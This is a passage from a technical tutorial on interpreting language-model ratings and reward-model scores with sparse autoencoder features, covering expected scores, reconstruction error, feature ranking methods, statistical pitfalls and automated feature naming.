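# Explaining a language model's scores with sparse autoencoder features

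## Scores, activations and sparse autoencoders

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people now use them to rate text as well as write it. They grade essays, compare chatbot answers and, in psychiatric research, have estimated how depressed someone is from a few paragraphs that person wrote. The model outputs a number without reasons. If asked for reasons, it generates more text, which may not describe the computation that produced the number.

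Another approach is to examine the model's computation directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of components called features. Some features respond to things a person can name, such as a citation or an apology. If such a feature pushes the rating up or down, it may be part of the explanation for that rating. Determining whether it also supports any claim about essays or depression is harder.

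### From text to a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the text ends with a request for a rating from 1 to 5, each of those digits is a possible next token with its own probability.

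For example, a model might rate school essays from 1 to 5 and, for one essay, assign the five ratings probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.15. The simplest way to read out the score is to have the model write a digit. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the essay gets a 4. Sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so the essay gets a 4 in about 40% of runs, a 3 in about 30% and a 1 in about 5%.

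One can also skip the writing and use the probabilities themselves. The expected score weights each rating k by its probability p(k):

S = Σ k · p(k) = 1(0.05) + 2(0.10) + 3(0.30) + 4(0.40) + 5(0.15) = 3.50

The probabilities here come from a softmax over the valid rating tokens only. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) fits the ratings of AI judges (language models prompted to rate or compare texts) to the spread of human ratings. It computes the probabilities this way at the last position of the prompt, so the model never has to generate any text. In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, Onysk and Huys (2025) had models fill in a depression questionnaire based on people's written answers. They labelled the four options A to D, kept only the logits of those four letters, and drew 50 responses from the resulting distribution.

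The choice of tokens needs some care because a "4" with a space in front of it and a "4" without one may be different tokens. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), which studies multiple-choice answers, pools the variants of each answer letter before normalising. The total probability of the rating tokens before normalisation is also worth checking. If the model was most likely to write "This essay" instead of a rating, the five normalised numbers can look sensible even though they come from a small share of the probability.

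Some models don't need rating tokens because they end in a numerical output head. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a small linear layer takes the model's internal vector at the last token of the text and returns a single number. Most reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score chatbot answers, work this way. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the head as r = w · h + b, where h is the last token's vector, w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant.

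The number from such a head is also a score S, but its scale means less than that of an expected essay score, where 3.50 lies halfway between two grades defined in the prompt. The standard training loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the reward of the answer that people preferred, r⁻ is the reward of the other answer, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. *OR Else* (2026) therefore calls the zero of the reward scale "not identified". A reward of 3.50 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward of another answer to the same question.

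### Why the expected score is the better target

Suppose that in the invented example someone removes one feature from the model's internal activity, and the probabilities shift a little.

| Invented essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.50 |
| Feature removed | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 4 | 3.38 |

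An analyst who recorded only the most likely digit would conclude that the feature does nothing. Sampling digits would eventually reveal the drop, but a single draw from either distribution has a standard deviation of about 1, so the analyst would need nearly 600 draws from each version before a difference of 0.12 reached twice its standard error. Comparing expected scores reveals the drop after one run of each version. Onysk and Huys otherwise sampled their questionnaire answers, but they compared expected scores when testing interventions on the model's internal state.

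There is decent evidence that the part of a mean rating after the decimal point carries information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave four models pairs of chatbot answers with known human preferences, and compared the mean of the rating distribution with its most likely value. The mean picked the preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. Where the models rated each answer by itself, ties account for most of the gap. On a scale of 1 to 9, without any written reasoning beforehand, the most likely ratings of the two answers tied in 17% of cases for GPT-4o and in 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied cases, the means still favored the preferred answer about 70% of the time. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found the same tendency with a cruder method. The average of several sampled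 scores correlated better with human ratings than the greedy score did, in one setting 0.346 against 0.273, though in others the gain was only two or three hundredths. Yes/no verdicts lose more information, because they reduce a continuous probability to one bit, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out.

The expected score is also smooth, so one can ask how it responds to a tiny change in a single logit. If u_k is the logit of rating k, then

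∂S/∂u_k = p(k) · (k − S)

For the invented essay, slightly raising the logit of 5 increases S at a rate of 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225, and slightly raising the logit of 3 decreases it at a rate of 0.15. The most likely digit has no such slope because it stays constant until it jumps to another digit.

The formula also shows that the method works poorly when nearly all the probability is on one rating. Every slope is then close to zero, because either p(k) is tiny or k is almost equal to S. With 0.99 on a 4 and 0.01 on a 3, a push on the logit of 3 moves S at a rate of about 0.01, fifteen times less than before. This happens often. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) reports models that put close to 100% on a single rating when they grade summaries. Dividing all logits by a temperature of 10 before the softmax, as that paper does, spreads out the probabilities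 and restores some sensitivity, but the score being analysed then differs from the one a user of the model would see. Another way to avoid the problem is to analyse the difference between two logits, such as the logit of 4 minus the logit of 3. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the difference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models for a short explanation before the rating, a technique called chain of thought, the rating distributions always became even narrower. For GPT-4o, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on one of the two datasets. Once the model has written that the argument is weak, most of the uncertainty about the rating is gone before it produces the digit. A prompt that asks for the rating immediately is therefore probably better for finding the features behind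 a score, although it may differ from the prompt in actual use.

The mean score treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and an essay with half its probability on 1 and half on 5 gets the same 3.00 as an essay with all of it on 3. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) finds that scores computed from the distribution usually beat single decoded digits, but stresses that reducing the distribution to any one number loses the uncertainty and disagreement in it. The mean is enough for most questions about features, but when a feature seems to have no effect, checking the whole distribution takes little work.

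### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model computes logits from text through a series of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to the vector at each token position. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP works on each position separately. The activation h is the vector at one layer and one token.

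One of the reward models that Nadaf examines, which is small by current standards, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector. When it processes a 500-token essay, it produces 16,000 of these vectors, or about 65 million numbers.

The position matters as much as the layer. In most language models, information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at a given token can reflect only that token and those before it. The logits for the rating depend directly on the final vector at the last token of the prompt. If the invented essay cites a book in its second paragraph, the citation is first represented at its own tokens, and attention in later layers has to carry that information to the end of the prompt before it can affect the score. An analyst may find the citation represented in both places or only at its own tokens. In the second case, the model represented the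 citation but may not have used it.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers first tried to interpret these numbers by taking the network's individual units, its neurons, one at a time and seeing which texts made each one active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in the older GPT-2. Many neurons responded to several things with no visible connection. The survey's example is a neuron active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

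The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each property as a direction, a particular combination of many neurons, and the directions overlap. Shu and colleagues treat this as the likely cause rather than an established one.

Two neurons can store three properties, A, B and C, as directions at equal angles around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three properties, so it is confusing to read alone. The properties can still be recovered by taking the dot product of the two neurons' vector with each direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

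When A and B occur together, the same procedure gives 0.5 for each, so it identifies the right properties but at half their strength. If all three properties occur together, their vectors cancel out. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when few properties are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most sentences contain neither Korean nor an HTTP request.

### The sparse autoencoder

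An SAE learns such directions from examples. It takes an activation h, describes it with a few active units out of a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activation from that description. The first half is the encoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

The second half is the decoder:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ z_i d_i

The matrix W_enc has one row per unit of the dictionary. The encoder subtracts a baseline b_dec from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with each row, adds that unit's offset from b_enc, and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The results are the feature activations z_i, which measure how strongly each feature is active at this token. The decoder starts from b_dec and adds each active feature's decoder direction d_i, multiplied by z_i. A feature is one unit of the SAE together with its decoder direction. Some papers, including *Scaling and evaluating sparse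 autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), call it a latent.

In the invented example, suppose one feature's row gives 2.6 at the last token of a citation, and its offset is −0.5. Its activation is their sum, 2.1, so it adds 2.1 times its direction to the rebuilt vector. A second feature has the same offset, but its row gives 0.3. This sum is negative, so the second feature's activation is zero and it adds nothing.

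The dictionary is much larger than the vector. Shu and colleagues cite SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, 8 and 32 times the length of the activation. With so many units to spare, an SAE could copy its input without separating anything, and the training has to prevent that. The classic loss has two parts:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term of the training loss is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, a coefficient the researcher chooses. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. At any practical value of λ, the reconstruction misses some of the activation. This missing part is called the reconstruction error, and part of the score may depend on it.

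The penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For a single feature with a direction of length 1 and true strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so training settles on a value that is too low by λ/2 however strong the feature is. Two common variants avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations at each token, setting the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. It penalizes the number of active features instead of their total strength.

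Sparse features often make sense to a human reader, but this is an empirical finding. These losses do not measure whether features are meaningful, so a low loss does not ensure it. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token, which could rebuild every activation perfectly by storing each one as its own feature, but would have no structure.

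An ordinary SAE's loss does not include the score either. The SAE trains on activations from all sorts of text, and researchers have to find out afterwards whether any of its features matter for essay ratings. Onysk and Huys use a supervised SAE, whose loss has extra terms for predicting people's questionnaire answers, so training links its features to those answers.

### The feature, the score and the outcome

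The outcome Y is the quantity in the world that the score is meant to track. For the invented essay, it is the grade a human marker gives. The score S is what the model produces, and a feature is something inside the model. The three are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. For example, "the model found that citing sources makes an essay better" could be a claim about any of them.

S and Y differ in real data. Onysk and Huys asked 704 people to describe their symptoms in their own words and then to fill in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire whose items are scored from 0 to 3. The model's scores, inferred from the descriptions, correlated with people's own answers at between 0.56 and 0.78, depending on the item. These correlations are high, close to those between people's answers when they complete the same items twice. But the model's scores were too high on average where people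 reported no symptom, and too low where symptoms were severe. An explanation of the model's scores in that study would have to cover this compression towards the middle, which is not a property of anyone's depression.

Y is also imperfect, because a questionnaire result or a grade measures the illness or the quality of the essay only indirectly. Onysk and Huys trace part of the mismatch to participants whose descriptions contained signs of a symptom that they denied on the questionnaire, or the reverse. Human markers also disagree, so *Human-Residual Steering* treats the human judgement of a text as a distribution, which a handful of ratings can only estimate.

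The feature whose removal lowered the invented score from 3.50 to 3.38 raises the model's score S by 0.12 for this essay. Let's assume it is active where an essay cites a source. If human markers also give credit for citations, the feature is part of the reason why the model's scores agree with theirs. But if markers check whether the source supports the argument, and the essay is full of irrelevant references, the feature is part of the reason why the model's score is too high. Removing the feature lowers the score by 0.12 in both cases, so we need the markers' grades to tell them apart.

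A feature can also correlate with an outcome without helping to produce the score. Nourbakhsh and colleagues searched for features that predict when a model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly and found many, but a large share of them tracked the format of the prompt, the letter of the correct option or the topic of the question. When they adapted an earlier method that picks out error-predicting features, 95.5% of the features it relied on failed their screen for such artefacts. If a model is bad at chemistry, for example, a feature for chemistry questions will predict mistakes whether or not it affects the answer.

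## Choosing an autoencoder and finding the features that carry the score

A small public SAE has 16,384 features for a single layer of a language model, too many to inspect one at a time. To explain a score, an analyst has to rank the features by their connection to it and inspect the top ones. The ranking depends on the layer, the tokens and the SAE, so the analyst has to choose those first.

### Which layer

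The usual choice is a middle layer, as a compromise between early and late ones. Activations in early layers mostly reflect the token itself and its neighbours, while those in the last layers, at the end of a scoring prompt, mostly reflect what the model will write next. A feature from the last layers may amount to "about to write a 4", which would track the essay scores almost perfectly without explaining any of them.

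The evidence for using middle layers is limited but consistent. Zhang, Liu and Du (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, predicted company earnings from SAE features at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Layer 12, near the middle of the model, gave 0.657, compared with 0.632 for layer 5 and 0.635 for layer 20. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of the larger Gemma 2 9B and also got their best results near the middle, at layer 20.

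Both results concern what an outside observer can predict from a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses gradients to pick, for each token, the layer that most affects the model's next prediction. The layer it picked was not necessarily the one that encodes the relevant type of feature most strongly. It is sensible to repeat the search at three or four layers and distrust a feature family that appears only in the model's final layers.

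### Which tokens

Looking only at the last token before the rating can miss features that affect the score. The rating's logits come from that token, but at a middle layer such as layer 12, information about the citation in the invented essay may not have reached it yet, so a citation feature need not be active there.

The alternative is to pool each feature over the whole text. Suppose the invented citation feature has an activation of 2.0 on 10 of the essay's 500 tokens and 0 on the rest. Its sum is 20, its mean is 0.04 and its maximum is 2.0. An essay twice as long with twice as many citations has a sum of 40, but the same mean and maximum. The sum grows with length, while the mean makes a feature that is strong in one place look negligible. The maximum avoids both problems in this case, although a longer text gives a feature more chances to reach a high value.

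*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) compared the maximum and the mean on a related problem, finding features that correlate with good answers and strengthening them while the model writes. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, the maximum raised the success rate from 44.64% to 67.50%, and the mean reduced it to zero. Cho and colleagues say that averaging dilutes sparse signals. Dilution alone should have left the rate near its original 44.64%, so the mean probably also led to the wrong features or badly scaled ones. On multiple-choice questions, where the model writes a single token, the two gave identical results.

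A rating is usually a single token too, so it makes sense to start with the last token of the prompt. A pooled search can still show what the model represented about the text. If a feature correlates with the score only after pooling, you need more evidence that it affected the score.

### A public SAE or a new one

Training an SAE takes a lot of text. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs and tracked some of them over 500 million tokens of training. Many of their quality measures came close to their final level by 50 million tokens, although they warn that small later gains may matter. Fifty million tokens is 100,000 essays of 500 tokens each, more than most scoring projects have. A project can add ungraded essays from the same kind of school, unless its SAE is supervised, like that of Onysk and Huys.

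Public SAEs are already trained, and many come with feature descriptions. Most of the studies here use Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, or Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The drawback is that these SAEs were trained on general text. If few of the training texts contained weak student arguments, the dictionary may have no feature that separates a weak argument from a strong one. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their earnings predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) list data coverage among the factors that affect which features an SAE can recover.

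A public SAE may also have been trained on the base model, while scoring prompts usually go to the instruction-tuned version. Cho and colleagues applied base-model Gemma Scope SAEs to an instruction-tuned model, relying on earlier reports that such SAEs transfer with little loss.

Where several SAEs exist for a layer, they differ mainly in width and in L0, the average number of features active per token. A lower L0 often makes the features easier to understand but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues found that no single L0 is best for every purpose, but they recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better and have more interpretable features, but most designs get worse at keeping a concept in one feature as they grow.

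One reason is feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may activate on 95% of them and miss the rest, because more specific features activate on those words instead. In the essay example, a feature for citations could likewise fail to activate on newspaper citations. An analyst who tracks only that feature would underestimate how much citations matter to the score. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, had the least absorption in the benchmark, though their reconstructions were slightly worse. I would choose a Matryoshka SAE where one is available, and otherwise an SAE of moderate width.

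### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

Before ranking features, it makes sense to check that the SAE has kept the information the score depends on. The check takes one extra run per text, which replaces the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, runs the remaining layers, and recomputes the score. In the invented example, the score drops from 3.50 to 3.42.

The difference of 0.08 is the part of this essay's score that depends on the reconstruction error. That is acceptable when a feature is worth 0.30, but it is a problem for the earlier feature worth 0.12. An average over a few hundred essays is more informative than a single essay, and it should use absolute changes so that a rise of 0.3 in one essay doesn't cancel a fall of 0.3 in another. The difference also depends on whether the reconstruction replaces h only at the last token or at every token. If it replaces h at every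 token, later attention layers use 500 imperfect vectors, and their errors can add up.

Public SAEs often come with a more general measure called loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss when predicting the next token, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. For example, made-up losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0 give 0.95, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by a fifth. The value is high because zeroing the whole activation raises the loss far more. The measure also averages over ordinary text, whereas a score depends on one token of one unusual prompt, so the scores still need to be recomputed even when the value is good.

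The missing part is not just random noise, so it can't be ignored. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the error from the activation, with about 247,000 activations from three Gemma and Llama models. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. The error's size was even more predictable, at 70% to 95%. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

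Engels and colleagues think the linearly predictable part contains features the SAE has not learned yet, which a larger dictionary might pick up. At a given sparsity, the remainder in the middle layers stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the remainder left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its features were harder to describe. Both parts increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to ignore.

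The practical consequence is to keep the error when changing a feature. Write e for the error h − ĥ. Removing feature i from the reconstruction and adding the error back gives

h_new = ĥ − z_i d_i + e = h − z_i d_i

so the only difference from the original activation is the feature. Suppose someone drops the error and gets 3.31 after removing a feature. Compared with the original 3.50, the feature seems to be worth 0.19. But 0.08 of that comes from the missing error, and the right comparison is with 3.42, which gives 0.11. Even this describes the model running on a reconstruction, so keeping the error is better.

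### Ranking by correlation

The simplest ranking runs the model on many texts, records each feature's activation and the score, and computes their Pearson correlation:

r_i = Cov(z_i, S) / √(Var(z_i) · Var(S))

The first stage of CorrSteer works like this, with the correctness of the answer in place of S. It needs no gradients, and it doesn't have to store activations because a correlation can be computed from running totals. The whole pipeline, including evaluation on 4,000 questions, took about nine minutes on one graphics card. Cho and colleagues put the minimum at 100 samples but found stable results only from about 4,000. The standard deviation across random seeds was 8.84 percentage points with the 108 samples from HarmBench, compared with 0.59 for a multiple-choice benchmark with 4,000 samples.

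They use the correlation only to find candidates, and their results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, show why. In 11 of 25 layers, the best-correlated feature had to do with formatting, such as semicolons or code syntax. Leaving out all of these formatting features preserved 89% of the improvement, so although they correlated with correct answers, they contributed little beyond what the other features did.

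CorrSteer also keeps only positively correlated features, because subtracting the negatively correlated ones didn't help and sometimes made the answers much worse. That rule suits a method for improving answers, but explaining an essay score also requires the features that lower it.

### Ranking by sparse regression

Correlation looks at each feature by itself. If essays with citations also tend to have quotation marks, both features correlate with the score, even if the model responds to only one of them. A regression that includes both can tell them apart, provided that enough essays have one without the other. Sparse regression chooses the weights β that minimise

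Σ_n (S_n − β₀ − Σ_i β_i z_ni)² + λ Σ_i |β_i|

where n runs over the essays. The penalty is the same kind that keeps an SAE's features sparse, and here it sets most of the weights to zero. The features with nonzero weights form the list.

For yes/no labels, Kantamneni and colleagues keep the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two groups of texts, then fit a penalised logistic regression to those features. For scores, one could choose the features by comparing the highest-scoring third of the essays with the lowest-scoring third.

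The method is unreliable when features are near-duplicates. A wide SAE may split citations into one feature for books and another for articles, or have two features that are active on nearly the same tokens. The regression can then put all the weight on one of them, and might put it on the other given a slightly different sample of essays. Repeating the fit on random subsets of the essays shows whether this is happening. If the weight keeps moving between two features, it is better to treat them as a group than to choose one.

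### Ranking by gradient

Correlation and regression both treat the model as a source of data. A gradient uses the model's own computation. It gives the slope of the score with respect to the activation, from which one can estimate what would happen without a feature:

S(h) − S(h − z_i d_i) ≈ z_i · (∂S/∂h · d_i)

The term in brackets is the slope of the score along the feature's decoder direction. Suppose a feature of the invented essay that has not yet been named has z = 2.0 and a slope of 0.15. The estimate is 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.30, so removing the feature should lower the score from 3.50 to about 3.20. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all features at every token, so we can add up each feature's estimates over the text without pooling.

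The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same down to z = 0. If the slope fell steadily from 0.15 to 0.05 as the feature weakened, the real drop would be 2.0 × 0.10 = 0.20. Averaging the slopes at several intermediate strengths corrects most of this error but takes a few more passes. If nearly all the probability is on one rating, the difference between two rating logits is again the better target. Either way, the result is a prediction that only ablation can confirm, by removing the feature and running the rest of the model.

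Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, call this ranking GradSAE and tested how much it improves on choosing the most active features. They used questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, so the starting accuracy was 100%. Setting the 10 most active features to zero reduced it to 91.81%. With the 10 features that GradSAE ranked highest, it fell to 51.21%. The advantage increased in later layers, where they removed the top half of the features:

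| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy after removing the most active half | Accuracy after removing GradSAE's top half |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53.42% | 30.58% |
| 20 | 73.83% | 9.06% |
| 31 | 69.52% | 6.53% |

So the most active features are not the ones that most influence the answer, especially late in the model. A comparison of two different questions about the same passage helps explain why. The most active features overlapped by about 90%, because most of the text was the same, while the features with the largest gradient estimates overlapped by only 50%. For the invented essay, this suggests that prompts about grammar and about the argument would activate much the same features, and that the gradients would show which of them affect each rating. However, the study did not test ratings, and GradSAE discards features with a negative influence, which an analysis of scores should keep.

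### Exact contributions

For some scores, no estimate is necessary. Many reward models compute r = w · h + b from the last activation. Splitting h into the SAE's baseline, its features and the error gives

r = b + w · b_dec + Σ_i z_i (w · d_i) + w · e

Each feature contributes exactly z_i (w · d_i). If the 0.15 in the last example were w · d_i rather than a local slope, the 0.30 would be exact. The formula also shows how much of the score comes from the error, and therefore whether the features account for most of the score. SARM, a reward model designed for interpretation, applies the linear head directly to the feature activations.

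This works only if the SAE sits directly before the head. If a normalisation step in between rescales the activation by its own size, removing one feature slightly changes the contributions of all the others. In many language models, the difference between two rating logits is also linear apart from such a step, so the formula approximates it well. An expected score is not linear because of the softmax. At the last layer, a feature with an exact contribution may still mean little more than "good answer", and the explanation then has to come from earlier layers.

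For an ordinary rating prompt, I would rank features by gradient first, because it is the only ranking that both works for a rating written as a token and uses the path from the feature to the score. I would then use correlation over many essays to check whether the same features matter beyond a single text.

### Score or outcome as the target

Each of these rankings needs a target, which can be the model's score S or the outcome Y. Features that rank highly against S are candidates for explaining why the model scores as it does. Features that rank highly against Y can form a new predictor built from the model's internal representations, but the model may use none of them in its own rating. For example, if the model represents spelling mistakes clearly but doesn't use them in its score, while human markers penalise them, ranking against Y would put the spelling feature near the top and ranking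 against S would not.

SAE-FiRE is a clear case of selection on Y. Zhang and colleagues collected 9,324 transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with analysts, from 2012 to 2014. For each call, they tried to predict whether the company's next earnings, reported about three months later, would be well above or well below the analysts' forecasts. They left out the cases in between.

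They ran up to 20,000 tokens of each transcript through Gemma 2 and summed each SAE feature's activations over the text. Then they ranked the features by how well each separated the two outcomes, using either decision trees or an F-test, which compares the difference between the groups with the variation within each group. The decision trees did better. They made the final prediction with a logistic regression on the top features.

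| Input to the classifier | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token activation of Gemma 2 2B, logistic regression | 0.628 | 0.761 |
| Last-token activation of Gemma 2 2B, small neural network | 0.634 | 0.770 |
| All 16,000 features of Gemma 2 2B, neural network | 0.642 | 0.774 |
| Best 1,500 features of Gemma 2 2B | 0.657 | 0.793 |
| Best 4,500 features of Gemma 2 9B | 0.668 | 0.801 |

The improvement is small, and the comparison favors the features because they cover the whole transcript, while the plain activations come from its last token. The summed features also grow with the length of the call, so the classifier may have learned something from length alone. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many companies beat the forecasts, so an accuracy of 0.793 could be close to that of always guessing the more common outcome. They also describe the split of the 2014 calls between validation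 and test inconsistently, once as random and once as by date.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't explain any judgement of Gemma's, because Gemma was never prompted to make one. The top features include financial terms and expressions of uncertainty, which sound relevant, but also references to urban environments. With 1,500 features in the regression, it would be hard to say what any one of them adds.

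CorrSteer's target, correctness, is a third kind because it depends on both the model's answer and the truth. The equivalent for essays would be the gap between S and Y. Features that predict this gap could show where the model is unreliable, but that is different from knowing how it arrived at 3.50.

### Length, chance and reused data

Text length is probably the most common confounder in this kind of search. Suppose a feature correlates with the invented essay scores at 0.30 and with length at 0.60, and length correlates with the scores at 0.50. The partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of length, has the numerator 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0, so it is zero. Adding length to a sparse regression also controls for it. But a feature can lose its correlation because it is how the model represents length, and the model may reward long essays. An analyst should therefore examine such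 features before discarding them.

Formatting details can be just as misleading. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found one feature that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. It was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The analysis used only the last token, which tended to be a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts. Ending every text with the same scoring instructions avoids the simplest form of this problem.

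Some features will also correlate with the score by chance. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a feature unrelated to the score has a 5% chance of passing. If none of 16,384 features had anything to do with the score, about 0.05 × 16,384 = 819 would still pass, and searching all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would produce around 21,000 false hits. Their correlations can be large in a small sample. With 100 essays, the strongest of 16,384 independent chance correlations is typically about 0.4, and with 4,000 essays it is about 0.07.

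The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000003 here. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and limits the expected share of false hits among the selected features, for instance to 5%. This is usually enough for a list of candidates that will be tested further. Dropping features that are almost never active in the essays also helps, as long as this is done without looking at the scores.

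Another option is to shuffle the scores among the essays and repeat the entire search many times. The strongest correlations in the shuffled data show how strong a correlation can arise by chance, even when features are correlated with each other. Cho and colleagues tried one such shuffle, and only one layer had a feature above their threshold, with a correlation of 0.038. Steering with the result gave 6.24% on MMLU, and steering with random features gave 6.29%. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%. The random features must have disrupted the answers altogether, so this part of the control is weaker evidence about the selection than it seems.

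The features at the top of a list got there partly through luck, so their correlations in the essays used to select them are too high on average. Significance tests don't correct this. A fair estimate needs essays that played no part in the selection, including the choice of layer, pooling method and number of features. The split has to be by essay, because tokens from the same essay are not independent observations. If the same students wrote several essays, it should be by student.

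A feature can also pass a test on new data from the same source but fail on other data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on unseen English sentences. The AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations because the feature hardly activated on the French phrase. Similarly, a feature that explains the scores of English essays may be inactive when the same model grades essays in another language.

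### Features against plain probes

An SAE is worth using only if it offers something that simpler methods don't. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a regression directly on the activation h. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

Their test measures whether adding SAE probes to the methods a practitioner already has improves results. For each task, it picks the method that does best on validation data and reports that method's AUC on separate test data. With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Interpretable features might have been an advantage with few examples, unbalanced groups or wrong labels, but SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average in those conditions.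 When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

In direct comparisons at the last token, SAE probes won in 2.2% of cases. Taking each feature's maximum over the text raised this to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a competing probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. The same objection applies to SAE-FiRE, which compares features from whole transcripts with activations from a single token.

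A plain probe is therefore the better first choice for predicting a human grade, because it takes less compute and keeps the information that the SAE loses in reconstruction. Explaining the model's score is a different task, since the model already provides the score and there is no need to predict it. A probe gives a single direction, which may combine citations, length and vocabulary, whereas the SAE divides the activation into parts that can be examined and removed separately.

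That advantage is smaller than it sounds. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it also responded most to punctuation, so this test would have revealed the full-stop problem without an SAE.

A plain probe is also a useful check on the SAE. Suppose a regression on h explains 90% of the variance in the scores of new essays, and a regression on the features explains 70%. Some of the information the model uses for its ratings is then probably in the reconstruction error or in features the regression left out, so naming the listed features more carefully won't recover it.

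## Naming the features and checking the names

A ranking gives numbered features and an estimated contribution for each. To explain a score with one of these features, an analyst needs a feature description, a few words for what the feature responds to. Suppose the unnamed feature whose estimated contribution is 0.30 in the invented essay is strongest on phrases like "some people argue that uniforms are expensive". An analyst might call it "mentions an opposing view", which suggests that the model raises the score when an essay considers objections. If the feature really responds to the stock phrase "some people", the model is raising the score for wording, which is a much worse reason.

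### Collecting texts and proposing a description

Because there are thousands of features to name, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions, which is called automated interpretation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline that several later studies adopted. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text and, for each feature, gathered 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active. They marked the active tokens, listed their activation strengths and asked Llama 3.1 70B what the excerpts had in common. A million descriptions would cost about $200 this way. The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do much better, and both models' descriptions were similar to a person's.

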